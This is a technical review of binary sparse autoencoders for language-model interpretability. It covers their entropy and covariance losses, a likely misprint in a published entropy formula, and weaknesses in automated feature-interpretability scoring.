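Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the similarity between a vector and its reconstruction is $s$, the squared error is at least $1 - s^2$ of the vector's squared length, even after the best possible rescaling. That is 54% for a similarity of 0.68 and 26% for 0.86. The error would be a larger share of the variance, because squared length includes the component that all tokens share, which the output bias can supply, and variance excludes it. Some of the error may come from differences between the training and test text.

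Cho and colleagues describe the errors in the table as low and attribute the poor cosine similarity to radial distortion, which they say the loss ignores. This explanation cannot be right, because a radial error changes a vector's length but not its cosine similarity to the original. A low similarity means that the reconstruction points in the wrong direction.

The table also shows that raw squared errors are hard to interpret on their own. With the stronger penalty, layer 5 has the smallest error despite the worst similarity, probably because its activation vectors are shorter. At layers 9 and 11, the weaker penalty improved the direction of the reconstructions but increased the squared error, so their lengths must have become less accurate on at least some tokens. Dividing each error by the variance of its layer's activations would have made the errors comparable across layers and with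 the FVU of other coders.

Cho and colleagues report that storage fell from 16,713 MB to between 141 and 270 MB, including the model, or about 1% of the original size. The starting size is hard to reconcile with the number of vectors, because 117,864 vectors of length 2,048 take up only about 966 MB as 32-bit numbers. Cho and colleagues present compression as a possible application, not a main contribution.

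### Splitting one quantity over several bits

Cho and colleagues expect their autoencoder to split a continuous quantity, such as the red, green and blue values of a colour, into several features. They note that their model finds more features in later layers, while the counts for ordinary sparse autoencoders stay constant. This would fit with continuous features being more common in later layers, though they say the idea needs further study. The evidence is weak because the counts for the gated baseline and the transcoder also rise steeply with depth in the same table.

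Splitting can work well in principle. For a strength spread evenly between zero and a maximum, a single on/off feature loses 25% of the energy, two evenly spaced levels lose about 6%, and four lose 1.6%. The number of features that must be on depends on how the coder forms the levels. In a nested code, each feature adds to the ones before it, so four levels take up four of the $k$ places in a top-k binary coder at full strength. Tamkin and colleagues also mention giving each level its own feature, which takes up only one place.

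Nested features are awkward to interpret. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that a person should be able to understand each feature separately, which they call independent additivity. The third feature in a nested code lacks this property because its vector makes sense only as an addition to the first two. Nested features also tend to be on together, which the covariance penalty of Cho and colleagues discourages. The penalty is meant to make features independent, but it therefore works against the most direct way of representing a quantity with bits, though the effect may be small at the default weight.

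### Mixing binary and continuous features

Quirke and colleagues propose a mixed coder but do not say which of its features should keep their strengths. If the aim is to have as few continuous features as possible, the single-feature calculation suggests choosing those with the largest $p_i\,\sigma_i^2$, because giving feature $i$ its strength back removes up to that much squared error. This rule favours features that fire often.

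If the aim is to save bits, the firing rate $p_i$ no longer matters. A strength stored in $B$ bits takes up space only when the feature is active, so it uses $p_i\,B$ bits per token on average, and the error removed per bit is $\sigma_i^2 / B$. Storing the strength of a feature that is active on 20% of tokens with a variance of 1 removes five times as much error in total as storing the strength of one that is active on 1% of tokens with a variance of 4, but only a quarter as much per bit.

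Both rules restore strengths to the features whose strengths vary most, which are also the features where a label such as "docstring" leaves the most unexplained. Squared error may also be the wrong guide, since a strength can vary a lot without affecting what the language model does next. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a more direct test on small circuits in a language model trained to have mostly zero weights. The test replaces each node's value with one of two levels, which are the averages of its values above and below a threshold. It gradually sharpens a smooth curve into this hard step during training, then measures how much the task loss rises. Applied to one sparse autoencoder feature at a time, the same procedure would identify features that could become binary without worsening the model's predictions.

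## Entropy, correlation and the independence of features

Removing activation strengths makes reconstruction worse, but it makes the entropy of a code much easier to compute. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record an outcome. For one on/off feature that is on for a share $p$ of tokens, it is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

The entropy of a binary feature depends only on its firing rate, which is the average of its zeros and ones across tokens. A feature that is on for half of tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that is on for 1% of tokens has 0.08 bits.

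The entropy of a real-valued code depends on the whole distribution of strengths, so computing it means estimating a probability density and integrating over it. Cho and colleagues estimate that numerical integration over $d$ dimensions with $C$ cells each takes on the order of $C^d$ computation. With ten cells along each of 2,048 dimensions, there are $10^{2048}$ cells.

Even after rounding to bits, the entropy of the whole code cannot be estimated directly. A dictionary of 8,192 on/off features has $2^{8192}$ possible codes, and no dataset could show how often each one occurs. Cho and colleagues instead add up the entropies of the individual features. This sum equals the entropy of the whole code only if the features are independent, meaning that knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. The same shortcut would work for real-valued features with a histogram for each, whereas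 a bit's entropy can be computed from its average alone, which training can push up or down through the straight-through estimator.

### The entropy and covariance losses

The entropy-trained binary autoencoder has two penalties besides its reconstruction loss. The first is meant to make the summed entropy small, and the second to make the features independent enough for the sum to be accurate. If $b_i$ is the bit of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is the share of the minibatch on which it is on, the published loss is

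$$\mathcal{L}_e = \alpha_e \Big(-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i\Big) + \alpha_c \sum_{i \neq j} \big|\text{cov}(b_i, b_j)\big|$$

The covariance of two bits is the fraction of vectors for which both are on, minus the product of their firing rates. It is positive if the features coincide more often than they would by chance and negative if they coincide less often. The penalty uses the absolute value, so it applies to both cases. Both weights are $10^{-7}$ by default.

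Take a batch of four vectors and three features:

| Vector | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Firing rate | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| $-p \log_2 p$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The entropy term is 1. Features 1 and 2 are on together for a quarter of the vectors, and the product of their rates is 0.125, so their covariance is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. The sum counts each pair in both orders, which gives 0.25. Feature 3 never varies, so its covariance with the others is zero. With the default weights, the total penalty is 0.000000125.

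On real data the sums are much larger. Cho and colleagues put the entropy late in training between 1 and 1,000 bits and the reconstruction loss between 0.001 and 0.01. They regard the two terms as balanced, but the weighted entropy is 0.0001 at 1,000 bits, which is 1% to 10% of the reconstruction loss, and a thousand times smaller at 1 bit.

A rough calculation suggests that the covariance term is stronger than the entropy term, because sampling noise adds to it even when features are independent. If all 8,192 features are independent and each is on for 1% of tokens, two features will usually be on together in none of the 512 vectors in a batch, and occasionally in one. Neither outcome gives a covariance of exactly zero, and the average absolute value is about 0.0002. Over 67 million ordered pairs this adds up to about 13,000, or 0.0013 after weighting. The entropy term for the same features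 is about 0.00005.

The covariance term penalizes even independent features when they happen to fire together, and the penalty falls as they fire less often. It therefore works as a second sparsity penalty from the first training step, whereas the entropy term starts only after the first quarter of training. Cho and colleagues do not report a run with only one of the two terms, so their results cannot show how much each contributes.

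The term also penalises covariance rather than correlation, so it penalises duplicate features least when they are rare. Two identical features that are on for one token in 1,000 have a correlation of 1 but a covariance of only 0.001. Two features that are each on for half of all tokens have a higher covariance, 0.0025, when their correlation is just 0.01.

### A missing term in the published formula

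The published entropy term leaves out the $1-p$ term of $h(p)$. The same formula appears in *二値化スパースオートエンコーダ*, a short Japanese paper from the same group (趙, 楊 and colleagues, 2026).

| Firing rate | Published term | Full entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.066 | 0.081 |
| 10% | 0.332 | 0.469 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.137 | 0.469 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is always on contributes zero under the published formula. It also contributes zero to the full entropy, because a bit that never changes carries no information. A code in which every feature is always on therefore has zero entropy, so low entropy does not imply sparsity. The part of the entropy that the published formula omits matters when a feature is on only some of the time. A feature that is on 90% of the time has the same full entropy as one that is on 10% of the time, but its value under the published formula is less than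 half as large.

The published sum is the correct entropy for codes in which exactly one feature in each group is on, such as those GroupMax produces. A choice among 64 equally likely features carries 6 bits, and 64 terms of $-\tfrac{1}{64}\log_2\tfrac{1}{64}$ add up to 6. The sum is not the correct entropy for the entropy-trained binary autoencoder, because any number of its features can be on.

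For $r$ independent features that are each on half the time, the published sum gives $r/2$ bits, but the true entropy is $r$. Cho and colleagues report $r$ on artificial data of this type and state that they calculated it with the published formula. The formula could give $r$ here only if the code contained redundant bits, such as one that is on when a direction is present and another that is on when it is absent. The covariance penalty discourages such pairs, and dropping one bit of each pair would lower both penalties without making reconstruction worse.

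The published term is more likely a misprint, because in an appendix Cho and colleagues define the information in a bit separately for the values 0 and 1, and the average of that is the full entropy. They promise to release their code when the paper is accepted. Without it, readers can't tell which formula they used for training and which for measurement. The choice affects training most for features that are on between about 37% and 50% of the time, because the published term pushes these towards being always on, while the full entropy pushes them towards being off.

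### Uncorrelated features can still depend on each other

If the covariance penalty reached zero, every pair of features would be uncorrelated. Uncorrelated bits are also independent, because their firing rates and the share of tokens on which both are on determine their joint distribution. Real-valued features can be uncorrelated but still closely related, as $x$ and $x^2$ are when $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1.

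But pairs can be independent when a larger group is not. Let features 1 and 2 be independent and on half the time, and let feature 3 be their exclusive-or, which is on when exactly one of the other two is on. The code then has four equally likely values:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each feature is on in two of the four rows, and each pair is on together in one. The covariance of each pair is therefore $0.25 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0$, so the covariance penalty is zero. The entropies of the three features sum to 3 bits, but the four equally likely codes carry only 2 bits, because any two features determine the third.

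The sum of the features' entropies is never smaller than the entropy of the whole code, and the two are equal only when the features are fully independent. The difference, called the total correlation, directly measures dependence, but computing it requires the joint distribution that Cho and colleagues set out to avoid. An encoder with a single step cannot compute an exclusive-or from two directions in the activation vector, but it can read one that the language model has already computed and stored along a separate direction.

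Low entropy does not make features independent. Two identical features that are each on for 1% of tokens have entropies that sum to only 0.16 bits, yet each fully determines the other. Conversely, 8,192 independent features that are each on half the time have the highest entropy possible for that many binary features.

Full independence may also be the wrong goal for interpretability. A feature for French text and a feature for French articles are correlated, because the second is on only when the first is. If the language model represents both, an accurate dictionary should contain both, and a strong covariance penalty would favour a different set of features that is harder to describe. Cho and colleagues' evaluation does not test whether the trained autoencoder recovers correlated features of the language model.

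### Tests against a known entropy

The artificial data described earlier provide a test because their entropy is known. Each of the $r$ perpendicular directions is included in a vector half the time, so the entropy is $r$ bits. Cho and colleagues used ranks $r$ of 0 and the powers of two from 1 to 512. For each rank, they generated 65,536 vectors, trained on 52,428 and measured the entropy on all 65,536. They set the entropy weight to five times its default and the covariance weight to ten times its default.

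With the penalties, the estimates closely matched $r$ at every dictionary size, which 趙 and colleagues report ranged from 1 to 16 times the dimension of the vectors. Without the penalties, the estimates were clearly too high but still followed $r$. This fits the earlier observation that entropy falls during training even when nothing in the loss rewards it. Redundant bits would produce such overestimates, since the sum counts a duplicated bit twice.

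This shows that training can find a compact code when one exists in exactly the form the autoencoder can represent. The artificial data consist of independent on/off features with fixed directions and sizes, which is also how the decoder builds its output, and they contain no noise or rare features. Activation vectors from a language model probably contain both, along with features that are correlated and vary in strength. The test does not show how the estimate behaves under those conditions.

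At higher ranks, the result also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The entropy measured directly from a set of 65,536 vectors can be at most 16 bits, because $2^{16}$ is 65,536. The estimate of 512 bits is for the process that generated the vectors, and it is correct here because Cho and colleagues built that process from independent parts.

Cho and colleagues also tested the estimator on real hidden states. They generated random sequences of $r$ tokens, each chosen from two fixed tokens, and collected the states at layer 12 of Llama 3.2-1B. The sequences have an entropy of $r$ bits, but this is only an upper limit for the states, because a hidden state may not retain everything about its context. The estimates were consistent with this limit. An estimator that returned values far too low would also pass, and they accept that the test can only supplement the artificial one.

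### Entropy by layer and position

Cho and colleagues then applied the method to ordinary text. They ran 262,144 passages from the Pile through Llama 3.2-1B and collected the hidden states at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and position and calculated the entropy of its code.

In every layer, the entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens, then levelled off, and stayed below 700 bits. In deeper layers, it was higher and levelled off later. Cho and colleagues conclude that each layer has a fixed bandwidth for information about the context and discards or distorts any excess. They call the result an implicit context window, which is wider in deeper layers, and suggest that it could help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long inputs. They say they have no evidence that such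 a window covers a continuous stretch of text.

The estimates could be too high or too low. Dependence between features makes the sum too high, at least under the full entropy formula. Reconstruction error makes it too low as a measure of the hidden state, because the code misses part of the information. Both errors can vary between layers. In the plot by 趙 and colleagues, the reconstruction loss axis runs from 0.001 to 0.007, so the codes being compared may differ considerably in accuracy.

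Differences in the length of activation vectors could produce the trend across layers even if every layer carried the same information. Suppose the vectors at one layer were twice as long as those at another but otherwise identical. As explained earlier, the encoder would give both the same code, and a decoder with doubled weights would reconstruct the longer vectors equally well in relative terms. But the reconstruction loss would double while the penalties stayed the same. This is equivalent to training on the shorter vectors with the penalties halved, and weaker penalties allow more entropy. The compression results suggested that vectors at layer 5 are shorter than those at deeper layers. Adjusting the penalties until every autoencoder reached the same fraction of variance unexplained would make the layers comparable.

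The entropy estimates can be checked at the lowest layer. Cho and colleagues appear to number the token embedding as layer 0, since their layers in another experiment go up to 16 and Llama 3.2-1B has 16 blocks. The embedding depends only on the current token, and the vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so its entropy at any position is at most 17 bits. A higher estimate would mean that the sum counts dependent bits more than once. Cho and colleagues do not compare their estimates with this limit.

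### Entropy and in-context examples

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from solved examples in its input, without changing its weights. Cho and colleagues studied it with SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Each input contained 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled sentences, followed by a new sentence and the word "sentiment:". They sampled 262,144 inputs and trained autoencoders on the hidden states at the final colon, where the language model predicts the label.

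Deeper layers again had higher entropy, but adding examples lowered it, even though the inputs became longer and the predictions more accurate. Cho and colleagues conclude that in-context learning works by removing information the task does not need, with the examples showing the model what the task is. They contrast this with the common view that the model learns something new from the examples.

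The finding is consistent with this account. With no examples, the model has to spread probability over many possible continuations after the colon, but with eight it can put nearly all of it on two labels. A hidden state that mainly encodes the choice between two labels could vary much less between inputs.

The lower entropy could also arise because examples draw the hidden states closer together. The autoencoder would then need fewer active bits to reach the same absolute error, even if the smaller differences between the states still carried the same information. One way to test this would be to train a classifier to recover irrelevant properties of the sentence, such as its length or topic, from the hidden states with zero and with eight examples. If the examples remove information, the classifier should do worse with eight. The experiment shows only that entropy and accuracy both change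 with the number of examples, so a causal test would add the suppressed features back and measure whether accuracy falls.

### Diversity of the decoder vectors

Cho and colleagues also look for evidence of diverse features in the decoder, using the spectral norm of the covariance of the decoder vectors. This is the variance along the direction in which the vectors vary most. For vectors of a given length, a small value means they are spread over many directions.

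The measure also depends on the lengths of the decoder vectors. Doubling every vector multiplies the norm by four without changing any direction. The vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) are spread evenly over a plane and have a norm of 0.5. Two copies of (0.5, 0) and two of (−0.5, 0) have a norm of 0.25, so they look more diverse even though all four lie on a single line.

With one-bit codes, the length of each decoder vector can store the feature's typical strength. In the ReLU baseline, the L1 penalty favours small strengths and long decoder vectors, which would raise that model's norm. Comparing the two models' norms therefore mixes differences in the vectors' directions with differences in their lengths. Rescaling all the vectors to length one first, or dividing the norm by the total variance, would remove most of the problem. With the second correction, the spread-out set scores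 0.5 and the set on a line scores 1.

Even a corrected measure would describe only the geometry of the dictionary, and the angle between two decoder vectors does not determine whether their features activate independently. For example, two features with perpendicular decoder vectors can be on for exactly the same tokens.

### Codes with a fixed number of active features

Quirke and colleagues train the top-k binary coder on reconstruction error alone, with no entropy or covariance penalty to encourage independent features. One-bit codes make independence easier to encourage, but they do not produce it by themselves. In this design, minimizing reconstruction error can even favor dependent features, because features that switch on together can represent different levels of one quantity.

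A fixed $k$ also makes full independence impossible. If exactly 32 features are on for every token, the number of active features is constant, but it would change from token to token if the features varied independently. The covariances between different features must therefore add up to a negative number. For rare features in a large dictionary, the effect on any one pair is tiny, but a feature that is on for half of all tokens leaves only 31 places for the others on those tokens.

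Adding the entropy penalty of Cho and colleagues to a coder that keeps exactly $k$ features active per token could do harm. The summed entropy is highest when all features are used equally often and zero when the same $k$ features are on for every token. The penalty would therefore push the coder toward index collapse, and only the reconstruction loss would counteract it.

Research on fixed-size binary codes usually aims for the opposite, which is even use of all the bits. Ramos and colleagues compared several ways to produce such codes for 1,000 images of handwritten digits. Each code had 1,024 bits, of which 16 were on. They measured how evenly a method used its bits with

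$$E = \frac{-\sum_j q_j \log q_j}{\log m}$$

where $q_j$ is bit $j$'s share of all activations and $m$ is the number of bits. A value of 1 means that all bits are on equally often. Ramos and colleagues call this quantity entropy too, but they treat a high value as good, whereas Cho and colleagues train for low entropy.

They also measured how well the codes preserved similarity between images. One measure was how many more active bits two images of the same digit shared than two images of different digits. The other was the correlation between shared bits and pixel similarity. The Gumbel-Softmax autoencoder usually separated the digits best, but its best results came from runs that used their bits unevenly. A stronger penalty for uneven use made the codes preserve less similarity.

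Only Competitive Sparse Codes, a method that two of the three authors developed earlier, exceeded 0.9 on evenness while preserving a meaningful amount of similarity. It learns typical patterns for small regions of the image with a local rule instead of backpropagation. Dictionary learning preserved the least similarity of the trained methods. It produces real-valued codes, which Ramos and colleagues rounded to bits afterwards. They attribute the loss to this rounding, which gives some support to training with binary codes from the start.

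The trade-off did not appear on every measure. Ramos and colleagues also checked, for each image, what share of the 30 images with the most similar codes showed the same digit. Across most methods, this share rose as the use of bits became more even. All these results come from the 1,000 digits that the methods were trained on, and Ramos and colleagues leave open whether the findings extend to more complex data.

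## Do on/off features score as more interpretable?

The main argument for dropping activation strength was that on/off features would be easier for a person to describe. A dictionary has far too many features for people to check this by hand, so both groups used language models. Their results disagree, partly because they tested features in different ways.

### How a language model scores a feature

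In automated interpretation, a language model called the explainer reads passages where a feature is active and writes a short description of what they share. A language model acting as judge then uses only this description to predict where the feature is active in other passages. The score measures how often the judge is right.

In early versions, called simulation, the judge predicted the feature's strength at every token, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true strengths. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) proposed yes-or-no questions instead, arguing that a sparse feature is off almost everywhere, so most of its variance comes from whether it is on. By the earlier single-feature calculation, this holds for a rare feature as long as the spread of its strength when it is on is smaller than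 the mean. Yes-or-no questions also cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

They defined two main tests. In detection, the judge sees a passage and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the judge decides whether the description fits the marked tokens. If the description is "words for searching" and the passage is "They searched the old house", the right answer in detection is yes. In fuzzing, it is yes if "searched" is marked and no if "house" is marked.

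A feature can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. The explainer described one feature in Gemma 2 9B as "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The feature scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge could recognise such verbs when they were marked, but 0.43 on detection, because so many passages contain one. Human ratings of 81 descriptions had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

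Quirke and colleagues report both tests as F1 scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{TP}}{2 \cdot \text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

TP is the number of active cases the judge labels active, FN is the number of active cases it misses, and FP is the number of inactive cases it labels active. The table compares four possible judges on a test with 50 active and 50 inactive cases.

| Judge | Active cases identified | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
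|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 40 | 10 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Always answers yes | 50 | 50 | 50% | 0.67 |
| Tosses a coin | 25 | 25 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Always answers no | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 |

An F1 of 0.67 is therefore a weak result, since a judge can get it without reading the description.

Quirke and colleagues chose F1 over accuracy because features are off far more often than they are on. But their test sets are half active and half inactive passages, so the scores do not reflect this imbalance. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge correctly identifies 80% of active passages but wrongly marks 20% of inactive ones as active. The F1 would be 0.80 on the balanced test but about 0.008 on ordinary text, because almost all the passages the judge marked as active would be inactive.

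### Weighting features by how often they fire

Once every feature has a score, the usual summary is a plain average. In a March 2025 update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that this can mislead. Someone who runs a prompt through a language model and looks at the active features will mostly see the ones that fire often, so those features should count for more. The frequency-weighted score does this:

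$$S_w = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the score of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is its firing rate.

Smith and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder designed to score well on the plain average. It has $M$ features and an $N$-dimensional input. All but $N$ of the features respond to particular pairs of adjacent tokens and are easy to describe. The other $N$ features reconstruct the whole input and have no particular meaning. If $M$ is much larger than $N$, the plain average is excellent, even though the easily described features contribute nothing to the reconstruction, while the weighted average is poor. Smith and colleagues recommend reporting both averages, and focus on the weighted one in their own experiments.

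The weighted average can depend on very few features. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one feature fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is 0.90 and the weighted average is 0.57. The effective number of features in a weighted average is $(\sum p_i)^2 / \sum p_i^2$, which here is 1.4. If a researcher draws 100 features at random from a large dictionary, the weighted score will depend heavily on whether the sample includes a very frequent one. Drawing features in proportion to their firing rates and taking a plain average would estimate the same quantity with much less noise.

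### Scores for the top-k binary coder

Quirke and colleagues collected activations over 10 million tokens and sampled 400 features per coder, 100 from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 was both the explainer and the judge. For each feature, the explainer saw 40 active sequences of 256 tokens, drawn evenly from the ten deciles of activation strength. The judge then classified 50 active sequences, also drawn by decile, and 50 random sequences in which the feature was off. Paulo and colleagues had used the same number of test examples, drawn the same way, to compare transcoders with sparse autoencoders.

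Sampling by decile makes a continuous coder's weak activations affect its score as much as its strong ones. A binary feature's activations all have the same strength, so its deciles are arbitrary unless the sampling used pre-activations. Either way, the test covers the full range of both coders' activations, not just the best ones.

On SmolLM2-135M, binary skip-transcoders matched or beat continuous ones on unweighted fuzzing in every layer and at every $k$. With frequency weighting they often scored worse, because they had more features that fire very often and score low. Quirke and colleagues describe the continuous coders in their abstract as slightly better after weighting, which is partly why they advise against binary coders.

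An appendix gives a different result for the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, with $k = 32$ and scores averaged over four layers.

| F1 score | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, unweighted | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, unweighted | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted | 0.702 | 0.670 |

The binary coder scores better on all four measures, and its lead is larger on weighted fuzzing than on unweighted fuzzing. The abstract does not mention this run, although the run's results contradict the conclusion about weighted scores.

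This result comes from only one run, however, whereas the results for the smaller model average three, and a weighted score from one sample of features can be very noisy. Quirke and colleagues also used different optimisers for the two models, so model size may not explain the reversal. The continuous coder's detection score also looks odd because it is 0.670 with and without weighting, while its fuzzing score falls by 0.12. This could be a coincidence, but if it is a copying error, the comparison on at least one of the detection measures is unreliable.

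The detection test is also hard to apply to very frequent features. A feature that fires on half of all tokens will be active somewhere in almost any sequence of 256 tokens, so there are hardly any inactive sequences to test it on. Quirke and colleagues do not explain how they handled these features, which count the most in the weighted averages.

They also tested whether features with high scores affect the language model's predictions more. They sorted the features of one binary skip-transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of activations, and set each group to zero in turn. Next-token loss rose by nearly the same amount for every group except two with very high scores, where it rose more.

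Features that matter more to the model can also score as less interpretable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) scored features from ordinary top-k autoencoders on GPT-2 by AUROC, the chance that the judge rates a random active example above a random inactive one. The 100 features whose removal did the most damage scored 0.47, no better than guessing, while 100 random features scored 0.75. When the two language models used as explainer and judge swapped roles, the gap shrank, with the most damaging features scoring 0.67 and the random ones 0.71.

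### The "search" feature and random negatives

Quirke and colleagues examined one binary feature with perfect scores on both tests, which they say they did not cherry-pick. The explainer had described it as the verb "search" and its variants, used in contexts of looking for something. The feature fires on "search", "searching", "looking" and "quest", but it stays off for several other instances of these words in the same passages, including one "Search" in a list of book titles.

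The test missed these instances because its inactive sequences are chosen at random. Suppose a concept occurs on 1,000 of 10 million tokens and the feature fires on only 370 of them. Fifty random sequences of 256 tokens contain 12,800 tokens, which include on average 0.8 of the 630 instances the feature misses. If one such instance caused a false alarm, a perfect F1 would fall only to 0.99, even though the feature misses 63% of what its description covers.

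This could favour binary coders, because squared error can lead them to drop weak activations, as in the earlier exponential example that kept only 37%. This removes the hardest cases from the active half of the test and counts them as inactive, where random sampling will rarely pick them. A coder can therefore score higher by firing less reliably. Quirke and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, so it is unclear how much of the binary coders' lead comes from it.

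Paulo and colleagues had already warned about random negatives. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage is unlikely to contain the relevant word. This means the test cannot distinguish a feature for a word from a feature for that word in a particular context. They suggested using features with similar decoder vectors to find harder negatives.

Delisle and Tan ran such a test, using as harder negatives passages in which the feature was off but another with a similar decoder vector was on. Across eight language models, the average AUROC of randomly chosen features fell by 0.08 to 0.16 with one pairing of explainer and judge, and by 0.04 to 0.10 with the roles swapped. The largest drop was on Gemma 2 9B, from 0.83 to 0.68. Chance is 0.5, so about half of that model's above-chance score depended on easy negatives. Nobody has published this test for a one-bit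 coder.

Missed instances are also common in continuous coders. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model passages that activate a feature, had it write similar ones, and checked whether the feature fired on those too. They tested an autoencoder with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from real activating text. They judged 83% of real activating passages the same way.

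An autoencoder can score high on interpretability without being fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed either the feature directions or the activation patterns at random values. These baselines scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on language models with random weights can score close to those trained on language models with learned weights. The scores still carry some information, since Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.54 for a completely untrained autoencoder and 0.74 for a trained one. But a binary coder could outscore a continuous one without its features being any closer to what the language model computes.

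### ComSem and burstiness

Cho and colleagues wanted to avoid giving language models long lists of activation strengths, because language models handle numbers less reliably than words. They designed their own method, ComSem (short for "common semantics"), which has three steps:

1. For each of 8,192 tokens from BookCorpus, rank the autoencoder's features by strength and record the token under the top ten.
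2. For each feature with enough recorded tokens (at least six in the published algorithm), show a language model five of them in context and ask what they have in common.
3. Show the judge up to eight more of the feature's recorded tokens and ask whether the description fits each one. The feature's score is the share of yes answers.

ComSem includes no inactive examples, so it measures how many of the tokens a feature fires on fit the description, but not how many other tokens would also fit. A judge that always answered yes would give every feature a perfect score. The instructions to the explainer limit this problem by forbidding very general descriptions such as "words", but "nouns" or "function words" could still score well for a feature that fires on only a few of them.

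Cho and colleagues count a feature as interpretable if its score is above zero, so it needs only one yes from the judge in eight tests. If the judge said yes to a wrong description 10% of the time, 57% of meaningless features would pass.

The ranking in step 1 needs a strength, which a one-bit feature does not have. Cho and colleagues substitute a quantity they call burstiness:

$$\beta_i = \log_2 |b_i - \bar{b}_i|$$

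Here $b_i$ is the feature's bit on the current token and $\bar{b}_i$ is its average over the evaluation set.

| Average value of the bit | Burstiness when on | Burstiness when off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | −6.64 |
| 0.4 | −0.74 | −1.32 |
| 0.9 | −3.32 | −0.15 |

The measure ranks features by how surprising their current value is, because the probability that a bit takes its observed value is $1 - |b_i - \bar{b}_i|$. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens scores −0.01 when it is on, close to the maximum of zero. Cho and colleagues argue that surprising bits carry the most information about the token.

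As the last row shows, a feature that is on for 90% of tokens ranks high when it is off. ComSem would then record the token as activating the feature, and the explainer would look for a common meaning in tokens where the feature is off. When the feature is on, it ranks too low to make the top ten often, so ComSem hardly tests the feature's usual behavior.

The ranking also affects how many features get a score. Each token fills ten places, 81,920 in total, and a feature needs several of them to be scored. A ranking that places rare features higher spreads the places over more of the dictionary. Cho and colleagues evaluated the same ReLU autoencoders twice, once with raw strengths and once after rescaling every feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Rescaling cut the number of interpretable features from 1,251 to 367 at layer 5, but raised it from 1,274 to 2,190 at layer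 9. The autoencoders were not retrained, so a feature count from ComSem depends on the ranking rule as well as the autoencoder.

### More features with lower scores

The table compares the entropy-trained binary autoencoder with the top-k baseline. GPT-4.1 was both explainer and judge. The average covers all features with enough recorded tokens, including those that scored zero.

| Source | Binary: interpretable features | Binary: average score | Top-k: interpretable features | Top-k: average score |
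|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 5 | 2,449 | 0.439 | 2,763 | 0.445 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 9 | 3,624 | 0.394 | 2,542 | 0.461 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 11 | 4,140 | 0.382 | 2,684 | 0.452 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 14 | 3,971 | 0.323 | 2,004 | 0.418 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, layer 20 | 6,805 | 0.348 | 2,508 | 0.425 |

The binary model has a larger number of interpretable features in four of the five layers, but a lower average score in all five. At layer 5 the top-k baseline leads on both measures, an exception to Cho and colleagues' claim that their model extracts the most interpretable features. The baselines' settings were also untuned, as discussed under reconstruction.

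Cho and colleagues say the binary model's average score is lower because it finds complex features that are hard to put into words. They write that if some low-scoring features are removed, the model has the best average as well as the most features. At layer 11, its best 3,500 features average 0.574, compared with 0.452 for the top-k baseline.

However, they removed low-scoring features only from their own model. The published figures allow a fairer comparison, since the average without zeros is the average score times the number of scored features, divided by the number that scored above zero. The "gated" column is the baseline with a fixed threshold of 0.5.

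| Source | Binary, as filtered by Cho and colleagues | Binary, zeros removed | Top-k, zeros removed | Gated, zeros removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 11 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, layer 14 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, layer 20 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

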